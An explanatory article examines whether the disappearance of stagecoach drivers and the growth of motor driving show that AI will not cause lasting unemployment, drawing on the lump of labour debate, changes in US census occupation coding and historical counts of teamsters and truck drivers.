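# The Stagecoach Driver and the Truck Driver: Job Loss, Renamed Occupations and What the Comparison Says About AI

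## The stagecoach example and the claim it is used to support

A stagecoach was a horse-drawn coach that carried passengers and mail along a fixed route, stopping at intervals to change horses. Driving one was ordinary paid work in Britain and North America until railways, and later motor vehicles, replaced stagecoaches. Hardly anyone earns a living that way now, outside tourist rides and film sets. But millions of people drive trucks, buses, taxis and vans, and statistical offices count most of them under headings that contain the word "driver".

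People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause lasting unemployment often point to this history or to one like it. The stagecoach version has no recognised author. It circulates as a common form of argument, and the vanished trade changes from one telling to the next. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Stagecoach driving was once a real occupation, and people lived on what it paid.
2. The occupation vanished.
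3. People who drive for a living nevertheless became far more numerous than they had been in the age of horses.
4. So a count of the jobs that a new technology threatens does not forecast total employment.

Few people would dispute that stagecoach driving vanished, but the claim that driving grew depends on what one counts as the same kind of work. An *occupation* is a kind of work that many people do for a living. A *job title* is the phrase a worker or employer uses for a job, such as "hack driver" (the driver of a horse cab for hire) or "chauffeur". An *occupational category* is a group of job titles that a statistical office counts under one code. If the office gives stagecoach drivers their own code, the number of workers under it falls to zero, but if it counts the same people with all other drivers, the number keeps rising through the change from horses to engines.

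A job is also a bundle of *tasks*, or units of work. A stagecoach driver's tasks included steering, managing the horses, keeping to schedule and looking after the passengers' luggage. A machine usually takes over some of the tasks in a job and leaves others. *Displacement* is the loss of work by people whose tasks a machine takes over, whatever happens to total employment. A coachman who lost his job when a railway opened was displaced even if the railway company hired ten other men the same week.

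If a technology removes L jobs, and G jobs appear over the same period that would not have existed without it, employment changes by G − L. Treating L as the loss to the whole economy therefore assumes, without giving a reason, that G is zero. In driving, G turned out larger than L, which disproves the rule that jobs lost to a machine equal jobs lost to the economy. But a single case can't establish that G always catches up with L.

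The example also uses evidence about drivers to draw a conclusion about all workers. So it works best as a warning. A forecaster who counted only the stagecoach jobs that would disappear would have got even the number of drivers wrong, and would have had little hope of getting the total number of workers right.

### The lump of labour fallacy

Economists call the error of setting G to zero the *lump of labour fallacy*. It is the mistaken assumption that there is only a fixed amount of work to do, so any work a machine does is permanently lost to people. Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, traces the phrase to an 1891 article on piece-work (pay by the item instead of by the hour) by David Schloss, a British writer on wages.

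Schloss's example was a dockyard workman who made washers on a boring machine. Piece-work had roughly doubled the man's output, and he felt guilty, even though his union had given him permission, because he believed he was taking another man's work. Schloss attributed this guilt to a theory that there is "a certain fixed amount of work to be done", which workers should spread thinly among themselves. He replied that the same theory would condemn good tools, because farmers who believed it ought to give up steam ploughs for wooden ones and eventually scratch the ground with their fingers.

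The washer example also shows why the amount of work in a trade changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine doubles what each worker makes and the price of a washer halves. If buyers now want three times as many washers, the trade needs 50% more workers. If they want only one and a half times as many, it needs 25% fewer. In the second case, buyers spend less on washers than before and spend the savings on something else, which somebody has to make. A trade can therefore lose jobs without the economy as a whole losing them.

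Textbook accounts rely mostly on that second route. Workers who leave a declining industry can move to growing ones, and the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the "Lump of Labor" Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) argues that new industries keep appearing because human wants have no limit. Many of the goods people now buy, and the industries that make them, did not exist a century ago. In *The Economics of Work and Technology*, Susskind (2025) explains that machines substitute for people in some tasks, which lowers the demand for their work, and complement them in others, which raises it. He argues that workers who feared machines in the past repeatedly made the mistake of expecting substitution to prevail, partly because it is easy to see, while complementary effects are scattered and indirect.

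The economics is sound as far as it goes, but the people accused of the fallacy may never have believed it. Walker complains that economists mostly apply the label to campaigners for shorter working hours, who have disowned the belief for more than a century. He found entries for the term in three economics dictionaries. All three linked it to proposals for shorter hours, but each explained the error differently, and none showed why such proposals depend on a fixed amount of work. Schloss himself had said that his lump had nothing to do with the length of the working day, and he favoured an eight-hour one.

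The phrase is older than the theory, too. The blog post *as common as ditchwater* (2016) quotes an example from John Mills's 1843 novel *The Stage Coach*. In the novel, a "lump o' labour" is just an amount of effort that deserves a fair return, and the post treats the "theory" as a caricature that Schloss pinned on the working class.

That goes a little too far. Schloss cited a rule of the Bradford lodge of the Labourers' Union against doing double work, on the grounds that it left others without employment all year round. Some trade unionists clearly did reason this way. But Schloss also saw that they had a practical motive that didn't depend on a theory about the economy. Men out of work drew on union funds, and desperate men accepted lower wages, which lowered everyone's pay.

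A more damaging criticism is that the economics is right overall but doesn't address the concerns of the workers who are displaced. The American economist Robert Hoxie made this criticism in 1917, in a passage that the blog post *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) reprints. Hoxie thought the economists' position "undoubtedly valid when applied to society as a whole" and in the long run, but he objected that for the workers concerned there is no society as a whole. A weaver who says "this loom will cost me my living" is making a claim about displacement, and telling the weaver that the economy will never run out of jobs doesn't answer it.

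"Luddite" is also used as a put-down for someone who fears technology out of ignorance. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Susskind (2025), in *Automation Anxiety*, thinks they were wrong to expect mass unemployment but had real grievances. Pay suffered even though productivity rose, and skilled crafts such as hand weaving became low-skilled work.

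### Vanished jobs in the argument about AI

Writing about AI now regularly lists occupations that have disappeared. Stossel (2024), in *AI Is Coming for Your Job?*, began with a protest by members of the Teamsters union against driverless taxis in San Francisco. A teamster was originally a worker who drove a team of horses pulling a goods wagon, and the union has kept the name. Stossel answered the protesters with examples of jobs lost in the past, including those of American farmers, who once made up more than 90% of the workforce, half a million typists, and telephone and elevator operators. He wrote that unemployment did not surge after these jobs went, and that it had fallen over the fifteen years before his article.

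The choice of period makes the case look stronger than it is, because the United States was in a deep recession fifteen years before February 2024 and much of the fall was recovery. Stossel is open about the weakest part of his argument. "My brain is too small to know what those jobs will be," he wrote of future work, adding that it would come anyway.

The lists sometimes differ on which jobs have vanished. *Job churn* (2025), a post on the marketing writer Seth Godin's blog, covers hand-weavers, mapmakers and photo lab technicians. It describes cash machines as transforming many bank tellers' jobs, while Stossel describes them as replacing the tellers. Whether tellers belong on a list of vanished jobs depends on whether one looks at their tasks or at the occupational category.

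A month after Godin's post, the economics site Econlib published a piece with a similar argument. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin warned that machines might eliminate as many as two-thirds of existing jobs. By 2025 the United States had almost 4.8 million people in computer occupations, many of them in kinds of work that barely existed when Rifkin wrote. The piece also cites Amazon, whose staff grew from 17,000 in 2007 to more than 1.5 million while it installed over a million robots. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a retailer can grow by taking business from other shops, whose job losses do not appear in Amazon's figures.

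The fullest recent version is *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published in May 2026. Its author, the partner David George, calls the fear of a jobless future the lump of labour fallacy "with updated branding". His examples include farming, which employed about a third of American workers in the early twentieth century and about 2% by 2017, and spreadsheets, which by his count eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs while the number of financial analysts rose by about 1.5 million. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’* that the firm has invested billions in AI and stands to lose if the public comes to see the technology as a job-killer. He acknowledges that this does not make the argument wrong.

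The closest parallel to the stagecoach story is in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, published on 19 November 2026 by the pseudonymous blogger Polemic Paine (2026) in answer to an Anthropic employee who expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable. Paine imagines asking one of the labourers who dug Britain's railway cuttings in the 1830s what the trains would do to employment. The labourer would have mentioned the coaching inns that were about to lose their trade, but not the package holiday, the commuter suburb or the spread of fish and chips to inland towns. Any honest list made at the time will look bleak because people can name the jobs under threat but not the ones that don't exist yet.

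A July 2026 Irish Times column, *If you think your profession is dying, it could soon be gone*, draws a less cheerful point from the same history. It compares today's would-be software developers with horse teamsters and argues that young people did most of the adjusting.

### Three questions to keep apart

Most of these writers blur three questions: whether the occupational category survives, whether total employment holds up, and whether the displaced workers do well. Historical cases show different combinations of answers. Driving survived as a category and grew. Farm work shrank to a tiny share of jobs, but total employment held up.

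Travel agents are the most instructive case. American travel agencies now employ about half as many people as in 2000, while the share of Americans in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as it was then. Average weekly earnings at the agencies rose from 87% of the average for all workers in 2000 to 99% in 2025. a16z concludes from these figures that the agents who left found work elsewhere. But the earnings figure covers only people still in the trade, and the national employment rate doesn't track individuals. It would be the same if a former agent had retired early or taken a worse job while a school-leaver found a good one. Only records that follow the same people over time can show what became of the former agents.

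The stagecoach argument leaves much unproved, including whether enough new work will come. Past cases make that a reasonable expectation, but demand for any one thing can run out. a16z grants that a household that has gone from no car to two may not want a third, though it finds the idea of a similar limit on demand for thinking absurd. When Thompson, in *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse*, asked the economist Alex Imas for the best opposing argument, Imas cited David Ricardo, a founder of economics who was at first sure that machinery would benefit everyone but later decided that it could hurt workers. Ricardo's gloomier prediction did not come true, as Imas says. Whether AI makes that harm more likely depends on how many tasks it leaves for people, which a list of past occupations cannot show.

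Timing and pay are separate matters, as Polemic Paine, an optimist, concedes by citing the period economists call Engels' pause. For about half a century from the 1790s, output per worker in Britain kept rising while ordinary pay hardly rose. A weaver who started work in the 1790s could have spent a whole career waiting for the gains. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sets out three views of what AI will do to jobs, and Lichtenberg reports that the most alarmed and the most excited camps disagree above all about how fast AI will progress, how fast firms will adopt it, and whether new jobs will arrive quickly enough for the people who lose old ones.

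A healthy total number of jobs also does not show who gets the new work. In *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) describes "frictional" technological unemployment, in which enough jobs exist but people cannot take them up because they have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place or find that the work on offer does not fit how they see themselves. A fifty-year-old coachman in a town the railway had bypassed might have faced all three obstacles. Susskind distinguishes this from "structural" unemployment, in which there is too little work to go around, and which he considers a real possibility with AI.

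The two possible mistakes also differ in their consequences. Lichtenberg observes that if the optimists are right, workers will find new roles in time, as they have before. If the optimists are wrong and governments have relied on them, millions of displaced people will depend on a safety net and retraining schemes that were not designed for so many.

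## How job titles become occupational categories

Part of the difference between the number of drivers counted in 1910 and the number counted today comes from changes in the rules for classifying occupations. People describe their work in their own words, and a statistical office sorts those descriptions into categories, using a list that it revises every decade or so. The United States is a good country to follow because, as Fabricant (1949) notes in *The Changing Industrial Distribution of Gainful Workers*, it has published occupation counts from every census since 1850.

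### From an answer to a count

In 1930 the coding clerks used the Census Bureau's *Alphabetical Index of Occupations* (1930). Alba Edwards, the bureau's specialist on occupations, compiled it largely from answers to the previous three censuses.

For a man who drove a taxicab, the census taker wrote "driver" in the occupation column and "taxicab" in the next column, for the industry or place of work. A clerk looked up "driver" in the index, found the line for taxicabs and gave the man a four-character code. The first two characters, 39, stood for his occupation and the last two for his industry. The bureau punched each code into a card, sorted the cards and counted those that matched. Its list had 557 occupations and occupation groups, some of which it combined before publishing the totals.

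Other people who answered "driver" got other codes:

| What the driver drove, or for whom | Code in 1930 |
|---|---|
| Taxicab, motor bus, ambulance | 39, then an industry code |
| Motor truck, tractor, moving van | 4X, then an industry code |
| Horse-drawn cab, express wagon | 4V, then an industry code |
| Any store; milk, ice or butcher's wagon | 86 90 |
| Mail wagon | 88 76 |
| Fire department | 80 93 |

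Drivers were therefore spread across several codes. For cabs and haulage, the code depended on whether a horse or an engine pulled the vehicle. For shops, it depended on the employer, because the index had one line for all store drivers and did not specify the vehicle. A haulage firm that replaced its wagon with a truck would have moved its driver to a new code, but a grocer who did the same probably would not have. The word "driver" also appeared in titles unrelated to vehicles, such as a shipyard's "driver, tree nails", who hammered in wooden pegs.

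Clerks also overruled people's recorded occupations. They had to code a carpenter under 17 as an apprentice carpenter, and a cook under 17 as a servant. If a woman's entry read "electrician" or "butcher", the clerk had to check whether her sex or her job had been recorded wrongly. These rules probably caught some errors, but they also pulled the counts towards what the bureau expected.

The procedure today is much the same. The American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's main source of occupation data, asks for a person's main occupation and then for their most important activities or duties, according to the bureau's *About Occupation*. Software codes the answers it can match, and clerks code the rest. If someone leaves the question blank, the bureau may assign the code of a "similar" respondent, based on traits such as age, sex, education and income.

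At the 2000 census the software coded only 56% of occupation entries, according to *Industry, Occupation, and Class of Worker In the 2000 Public Use* from IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that publishes samples of individual census records. Clerks in Jeffersonville, Indiana, compared the remaining answers with an alphabetical index, much as their predecessors had in 1930. The current index lists more than 31,000 occupation titles, according to the Census Bureau's *Industry and Occupation Indexes*, and staff update it by reading survey answers. Coders settle the industry first, because it can limit which occupation codes are valid. *Collecting and Using Industry and Occupation Data* gives the example of labourers, who have different codes on a farm and on a building site.

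The question about duties matters for drivers too. The federal standard of 2000 had one category for transit and intercity bus drivers and another called "bus drivers, school", which also included people who drive elderly or disabled passengers. If someone wrote only "bus driver", a coder could not tell which category applied.

### How the list changes

A *reclassification* changes which job titles belong to which occupational category. Between 2010 and 2018 the Census Bureau deleted 125 of its 540 occupation codes and added 155, leaving 570. The bureau says comparisons over time usually fail because part of one category has moved into another, so the deletions do not mean that nearly a quarter of occupations disappeared.

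The mildest change to a category is a new name. In 1940 the bureau shortened one heading to "Teamsters" without moving any workers in or out of the category. Ten years earlier, it had created that category by merging carriage drivers with teamsters and draymen, who drove low carts for heavy goods. The 1920 list, which appears in IPUMS's *1920 Occupation Codes*, had one line for carriage and hack drivers and another for draymen and teamsters. It grouped log-hauling teamsters with lumbermen, and coachmen with household servants. After the merger, the published figures counted horse-cab drivers and men who hauled bricks together, and researchers can separate them only by going back to the original answers.

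A split does the reverse and can be just as awkward. Meyer and Osborne (2005), of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, give an example in *Proposed Category System for 1960-2000 Census Occupations*. The 1970 census had one category for retail sales workers other than clerks. The 1980 rules divided the same people, about half a million, among seven categories. The largest, for people selling cars and boats, received 37%, followed by furniture (20%), hardware (16%), and radios, televisions and appliances (15%). A researcher who assigned everyone in the 1970 category to its largest successor would wrongly count most of them as car or boat sellers.

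Sometimes a job moves to a different part of the list. The 1910 census counted pilots, listed as aeronauts, among the showmen, which was reasonable when flying was mostly a fairground attraction. By 1920 aviators had their own category. The Census Bureau first listed airline stewardesses in 1940 under registered nurses, because airlines required them to be nurses. It moved them to housekeepers and stewards in 1950 and gave them their own category in 1970.

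Finally, the census can merge a shrinking category into a catch-all one. Many groups in census lists end with a line marked "not elsewhere classified", or n.e.c., for workers who fit no named category. Hostlers, who looked after horses at inns and stables, had their own line in the 1920 list. In 1940 the bureau made hostler one of the titles under labourers n.e.c. and stopped publishing a separate count.

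### What the list is for, and why it lags

Since 2000 the census codes have followed the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which the White House budget office issues for all federal agencies. Work on a common standard began in the mid-1960s because agencies were using lists that did not match, and the first SOC manual came out in 1977. The SOC classifies paid work by what people do. The Census Bureau's stated uses for occupation data include planning job training, enforcing anti-discrimination laws and helping companies decide where to build. These uses require a good description of current occupations, but not a record of the older trades they grew out of.

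From 1870 to 1930 the census arranged occupations by industry, and according to an essay in Historical Statistics of the United States, government publications did not always distinguish the two. From 1940 the census grouped people by a mixture of the work they did, the skill it took and their social standing. In the 1950 version, which IPUMS reproduces, a railway conductor is classed with managers and officials, the engineer driving the same train with craftsmen, and the brakeman with operatives, meaning semi-skilled workers. Truck drivers are also operatives, but teamsters are labourers. A man who switched from driving horses to driving a truck therefore moved up a class in the statistics, regardless of any change in his pay.

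The 1980 list brought the train crew together under transport, though IPUMS's *1980 Occupation Codes* notes that its large groups still ran roughly from higher to lower social standing. The SOC of 2000 completed the change to grouping by field of work. It sorted nearly everyone into 23 job families, each containing people in the same field at different levels of skill, so a carpenter, the carpenter's helper and their supervisor all belong to construction. This helps people who plan training for an industry, but it makes work harder for historians, because the SOC spread the old craftsmen, operatives and labourers over four of the new families. Historians can extend a series for "operatives" past 2000 only by rebuilding it from the detailed codes.

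Revisions also come late, for mostly sensible reasons. Census codes change only after the SOC has changed. Specialists propose new categories for jobs whose tasks differ clearly from those of existing jobs and that seem likely to grow, but they have often guessed wrong, and many occupations they once called "emerging" never grew much. A survey may also include too few people in a young occupation to support a reliable count. Each change also makes comparison with earlier years harder, which discourages revision. The title of car mechanic, for example, was in the index by 1910, when the country had just under half a million registered cars. By 1920 it had 8 million, but the bureau still counted car mechanics among "other" mechanics and published no separate figure until 1930.

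### Making old and new counts comparable

Anyone who wants a long series has to estimate what an old count would have been under newer rules. The basic tool is a comparability factor:

comparability factor = count under the new rules ÷ count under the old rules, for the same people

Multiplying an old published count by the factor makes it comparable with counts made under the new rules. Edwards calculated such factors for the change of rules between 1930 and 1940. They appear in the Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940*, the first part of a report he completed in 1943.

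One of them concerns the owners and managers of eating and drinking places. The 1930 census had published a count of 165,406, and Edwards gave the category a factor of 1.08:

165,406 × 1.08 = 178,638

The 1940 rules would have put about 13,200 more people in the category in 1930 than the 1930 rules did. The 1940 census counted 273,163 people in it, a rise of 65% from the published 1930 figure but 53% from the adjusted one. For managers of street railways, buses, taxis and trucking firms, the factor was 0.97, which lowers the 1930 count from 44,693 to 43,352. The 1940 count was 35,882, a fall of 20% from the published figure but 17% from the adjusted one.

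These corrections are modest and allow only for changes in the classification. They do not adjust for the 1940 census's switch from counting "gainful workers" to counting the "labor force". Edwards also applied each 1930 factor to the counts for 1920 and 1910, assuming that the rules would have misplaced the same share of people in those years. That assumption is risky for eating and drinking places, since saloons were legal in 1910 and Prohibition had closed them by 1930. Edwards warns in his notes that some of the earlier figures may be less reliable.

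There is a subtler limit as well. A factor measures only the net change. If a category has N members under the old rules, and the new rules send O of them elsewhere and bring in I people from other categories, then

factor = 1 + (I − O) ÷ N

If a category of 1,000 people loses 200 members and gains 200 others, its factor is exactly 1.00, although a fifth of its members have changed. Many of Edwards's factors are 1.00 or close to it, which shows that those categories stayed about the same size but is weaker evidence that they kept the same members.

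For the decades before 1930, Edwards had rougher data. Early censuses put huge numbers of people under "laborers (not specified)", and in many notes in the Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1940* he moves some of them to the trades where he thought they belonged. In one note he adds 93,805 operatives to the count for 1900. In others he adds people to make up for an undercount in thirteen Southern states. These are informed guesses. *Occupational Trends in the United States 1900 to 1950*, which carried the series forward on the 1950 definitions, kept his basic assumptions and estimates except where firm statistical evidence supported a change. Modern charts of American occupations that draw on that series therefore depend partly on his judgement.

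Later researchers have been able to use Census Bureau tables that show how people coded under one list of occupations would have been coded under another. The tables show flows between categories that a single factor cannot. Meyer and Osborne reproduce part of the table for 1970 and 1980. Of the people classified as accountants under the 1970 rules, 86% were classified as "accountants and auditors" under the 1980 rules. The rest were split among four other categories, including bookkeeping clerks and financial managers.

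Researchers use such tables to build a *crosswalk*, which links the codes of one classification to those of another so that they can compare counts over time. The best known for American history is OCC1950, a variable in which IPUMS gives each worker a code from the 1950 census list, whatever year the worker lived in. For many of the older samples, IPUMS staff coded people's written answers directly into the 1950 categories. For later years they translated the later codes into 1950 codes, so everyone in a later category goes to the same 1950 category, including the minority who don't belong there. IPUMS warns that the translation is particularly problematic from 1980 onward.

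Using the 1950 list for later censuses loses detail. The list had 287 occupations, while the 2000 census had 543. Computer programmers, for example, have no separate category in OCC1950. Meyer and Osborne therefore built an alternative based on the 1990 list, which has 389 categories and starts in 1960. They merged categories they could not trace reliably into broader ones, and they put the 1970 retail sales workers under "salespersons not elsewhere classified". This made the categories more consistent but less detailed, and nobody has found a way to avoid that tradeoff.

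### Two ways to misread a series

An occupation can seem to vanish when the census reclassifies it. The 1950 census had eleven categories for apprentices, including apprentice electricians, carpenters and masons, but by 2000 there were none. Electricians still train apprentices, but the census now counts those apprentices as electricians. Meyer and Osborne say they don't know why the census dropped the categories. Inventors had their own category in the first decades of the twentieth century, until the bureau moved them into "professional workers n.e.c." (not elsewhere classified) in 1940. Older tables are even more misleading, and a reader who took them literally would conclude that most American trades died out during thirty years of rapid industrial growth. Fabricant found that the number of occupations for which the census published figures fell from 584 in 1860 to 218 in 1890.

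When errors of this kind occur, the count usually drops sharply in the year of a revision while another category, often a remainder, jumps. Meyer and Osborne used this pattern to test their own categories. They looked for sudden changes between censuses in a category's share of workers, its average earnings and the spread of those earnings, because a sharp break probably reflects a new definition and not a real event. They acknowledge that the test catches only gross mistakes.

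Counts can also mislead in the opposite way, because an occupation can seem to persist when its label stays the same but the work changes. Meyer and Osborne give the example of nursing. New technology has greatly altered what nurses do, but the census category has kept a consistent definition, so a chart of the number of nurses shows no break. Blacksmiths, by contrast, had a category only until 1970. Meyer and Osborne attribute the difference to how the occupations are defined. When a category is defined by the service workers provide, new technology changes the work inside it, but it can eliminate a category defined by particular tasks or tools.

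Horse drivers fit both descriptions, since "teamster" refers to the team of horses and "driver" to the service. The IPUMS table of OCC1950 categories lists teamsters only in the samples from 1910 to 1970, although the trade is older, but it lists truck and tractor drivers in every census from 1850. Motor trucks did not exist in 1850, so the people counted as truck drivers that year presumably drove wagons, and coders gave them the nearest heading on the 1950 list.

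## Counting drivers, from horse teams to motor trucks

The stagecoach argument depends on the number of stage drivers falling to almost nothing while the number of people who drive for a living grows. Several official data series show the growth, but the fall in stage drivers is much harder to document because American census tables of the time grouped them with other men who worked with horses.

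### Stage drivers and the railways

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Persons Engaged in Each Occupation*, a table from the 1870 census, has no line for stage drivers, although it has lines for groups as small as 473 mule-packers and 276 lamplighters. It lists employees of railroad, street railroad, express and telegraph companies separately, but not those of stage companies. Most stage drivers are probably among the 120,756 "draymen, hackmen, teamsters, &c.", who made up just under 1% of the 12.5 million people with an occupation. A few may be among the 4,152 employees of unspecified trading and transportation companies.

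People did give "stage driver" as their job. The University of Virginia's *Occupation Names*, an index to a local census database, lists the title separately from driver, carriage driver, teamster, wagoner and drayman. Some handwritten returns therefore had detail that was left out of the printed totals. A researcher could count the stage drivers in the returns but would miss any who answered "driver".

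An 1860 list of occupations on the West Virginia Archives and History website also includes no stage drivers. It has 509 drivers, 423 teamsters and 213 carters, and its 1,583 railroad men outnumber those three groups combined. The list must cover all of Virginia before West Virginia separated, since it includes 1,257 oystermen.

The 1861 census of England and Wales comes closer to a count of coachmen. *Occupations of Males aged 20 Years and upwards in Districts*, PastPlace's transcription of one of the census tables, lists 16,681 coachmen outside domestic service, 8,608 drivers of cabs and similar carriages for hire, and 56,791 carters, carriers and draymen. The coachmen presumably include town omnibus drivers, so this is not a count of stagecoach drivers either. The table puts 46,260 men under "Carriers on Railways", including 9,342 engine drivers and related workers. It classes another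 25,140 railway labourers and 6,176 platelayers, who laid and repaired track, among workers in stone and clay.

Railways had a large workforce decades before motor vehicles mattered. American railroads employed more than 150,000 people in 1870, not counting clerks, and the first commercial motor truck was not sold until 1897, according to *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024), a study of American horse drivers and the arrival of trucks. Railways ended most long-distance coaching, and stage lines lasted longest where the tracks had not yet arrived. Motor vehicles later took over the local work that trains had never done.

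The usual story combines these two changes and goes straight from the coach to the truck. A stage driver who lost his route in the 1840s lost it to a train crew, who also carried passengers and mail between towns on a timetable. Neither country counted train crews with road drivers. Even in England, where the man who drove the train was called an engine driver, the census listed him under railways. A series for "drivers" that starts in the coaching age therefore includes the jobs railways destroyed but not the ones they created.

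Horse driving as a whole grew while the railways spread. Cavounidis and colleagues estimate that the United States had 153,852 male teamsters in 1880 and 407,747 in 1900, or 1.0% and 1.75% of employed men. They attribute the increase to industrial expansion and population growth. Railways probably helped too, since trains carried goods only as far as the station and someone with a wagon had to haul them from there.

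### Cars came before trucks

The motor vehicle first replaced horses in carrying people. In 1910 the United States had almost 460,000 registered cars and only about 10,000 registered trucks, Cavounidis and colleagues report. By 1920 it had more than 8 million cars and just over a million trucks. The jobs that depended on horse-drawn passenger traffic shrank quickly over that decade:

| Occupation | 1910 | 1920 |
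|---|---|---|
| Carriage and hack drivers | 35,000 | 10,000 |
| Hostlers and stablehands | 63,000 | 19,000 |
| Coachmen and footmen in domestic service | 25,667 | 2,427 |
| Chauffeurs | 46,000 | 285,000 |

The three horse occupations lost about 92,000 workers, and chauffeurs gained 239,000. The figures for coachmen and footmen come from DoHistory's *Gainful Workers 10 Years Old and Over, by Occupation and Sex*, a reprint of a 1930 census table, and the rest come from Cavounidis and colleagues.

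The word "chauffeur" covered more in 1910 and 1920 than it does now, so the figures don't show that chauffeurs replaced cabmen and coachmen more than twice over. Another set of tables, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*, gives detailed occupations for 1900 to 1970. Its figures for bus, taxi and truck drivers combined are 46,000 in 1910 and 285,000 in 1920, exactly the numbers that Cavounidis and colleagues give for chauffeurs. The chauffeurs of 1920 evidently included truck drivers, some of whom had taken over work from teamsters rather than cabmen. According to a note to the DoHistory table, some laundry deliverymen were probably counted as chauffeurs too.

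Trucks took longer because for years they were not clearly cheaper. Cavounidis and colleagues cite a 1913 comparison in *Scientific American* in which horses hauled half-ton and two-ton loads further per dollar than petrol trucks did, though not as far as electric trucks. Trucks also needed better roads, which local governments had to pay for. As late as 1915, a Boston newspaper was still considering a mixture of horses and motors.

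The First World War sped up the spread of trucks. Britain and France bought large numbers of American trucks, the United States designed standard models for its own army, and manufacturers built thousands of them. After the armistice, military trucks entered the civilian market in large numbers until 1921. The country had 250,000 registered trucks in 1916, and registrations rose by almost 300,000 between 1918 and 1919 alone. Pneumatic tyres helped trucks spread further in the 1920s. By 1929 there were about 3.5 million trucks and 23 million cars.

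Even then, trucks had mostly replaced wagons rather than trains. Intercity trucking accounted for little more than 1% of freight ton-miles (one ton moved one mile) in 1929, though it was growing by 18% a year. Long-distance truck drivers, who look most like modern stagecoach drivers, came later and took work mainly from the railways.

### Two counts of the teamsters

Counts of the men who drove horses for a living in these decades differ by source. Edwards, of the Census Bureau, published one series in 1943, and Cavounidis and colleagues made another from the individual records of the same censuses. Both cover males aged ten and over.

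| Year | Edwards | Recount | Recount compared with Edwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 361,308 | 407,747 | 13% higher |
| 1910 | 443,735 | 421,983 | 5% lower |
| 1920 | 419,450 | 350,657 | 16% lower |
| 1930 | 111,178 | 177,815 | 60% higher |

Edwards's series covers draymen, teamsters and carriage drivers, so it includes men who drove passengers. It excludes shop deliverymen, many of whom drove wagons, and teamsters who hauled logs. A footnote in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930*, which contains his figures, shows that he added an estimated 13,507 foresters and forestry teamsters to the forestry total for 1900.

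The recount started with everyone IPUMS had coded as a teamster. From 1910 onwards, IPUMS had coded teamsters in some industries as labourers or deliverymen, so the researchers went back to what people had told the census taker. They added anyone whose answer contained "team", along with drivers, wagoners and draymen in the trucking industry. Then they removed anyone whose answer contained "truck", "motor", "hostler", "stable" or "groom". They kept the shop deliverymen Edwards had left out.

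These rules explain some of the gap. Log haulers and shop deliverymen raise the recount in 1900, and carriage drivers raise Edwards's figure in 1910. The word searches probably caused errors too. People in the 1900s also used "truck" for a heavy horse-drawn wagon, and a 1909 article that the researchers cite compares motor trucks with horse-drawn ones. A man who told the census taker he was a "truck driver" may have had a team of horses, and the recount would have dropped him. By 1930 the searches probably made the opposite error, because someone who answered "driver" and worked for a haulage firm would count as a teamster even if the firm no longer had horses.

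Cavounidis and colleagues say their estimates closely match the official ones, which is fair for the general pattern, because both series peak in 1910, dip by 1920 and fall sharply by 1930. But Edwards's official figures fall by 73% in the 1920s, while the recount falls by 49%. The number of horse drivers left in 1930 was probably somewhere between the two counts, since Edwards missed some of them and the recount probably included some truck drivers.

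### From 1930 to the modern truck driver

The U.S. Census Bureau's tables for 1900 to 1970 continue the count. They cover people aged 14 and over, and their teamster figures are close to Edwards's. All numbers below are in thousands.

| Year | Teamsters | Bus, taxi and truck drivers | Deliverymen and routemen | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 374 | none listed | 167 | 29,030 |
| 1910 | 441 | 46 | 230 | 37,291 |
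| 1920 | 412 | 285 | 170 | 42,206 |
| 1930 | 120 | 972 | 187 | 48,686 |
| 1940 | 31 | 1,515 | 294 | 51,742 |
| 1950 | 23 | 1,808 | 253 | 58,999 |
| 1960 | 22 | 2,019 | 438 | 67,990 |
| 1970 | 8 | 1,852 | 649 | 80,603 |

In the 1920s, the number of teamster jobs fell by 292,000 while the number of motor driver jobs rose by 687,000. The teamster category kept shrinking for another forty years but still contained 8,000 people in 1970. A category that nearly everybody regards as extinct took most of a century to disappear.

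Most of the apparent fall in motor drivers during the 1960s came from a change in classification. The 1970 rules took tractor drivers out of the truck drivers' category. Applying those rules to 1960 lowers that year's total from 2,019,000 to 1,906,000 and reduces the fall over the decade from 167,000 to 54,000. Under the same rules, the number of deliverymen rose by 40% over the decade, from 462,000 to 649,000.

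Later figures come from a survey of employers, which excludes self-employed truckers, so they are not directly comparable with the census series. The Federal Highway Administration's *Employment in Selected Freight Transportation and Freight-Transportation Related Occupations* divides truck drivers into three categories: drivers of heavy trucks, drivers of light or delivery trucks, and driver/sales workers, who also sell goods along their route. The three categories totaled about 3.03 million drivers in 1999 and 2.90 million in 2004. The agency's *Freight Facts and Figures 2011* (2011) gives a 2010 total of nearly 2.62 million.

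That is a fall of about 13% in eleven years, before any driverless trucks or vans were in commercial use. The recession of 2008 and 2009 must account for some of it. But the number of light-truck drivers had already fallen every year from 1999 to 2004, while the number of heavy-truck drivers hardly changed. Light-truck driving accounted for about 300,000 of the 400,000 jobs lost by 2010. People who cite truck driving as the great success among jobs that machines transformed are usually thinking of the years before 1960.

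### Three definitions of a driver

The census figures support three accounts of the same history, depending on who counts as a driver. The comparison below runs from 1910, when the census first counted motor drivers, to 1970, when it last counted teamsters.

The narrow definition covers people who drive horses to carry passengers, as stagecoach drivers did. In 1910 that meant 35,000 carriage and hack drivers and about 26,000 coachmen and footmen, or about 61,000 in all. The total includes footmen, who did not drive, because the census counted them with coachmen. By 1970 the list had no line for any of these jobs. Drivers of tourist carriages would have been among the 8,000 teamsters, if the census counted them separately from other workers at all.

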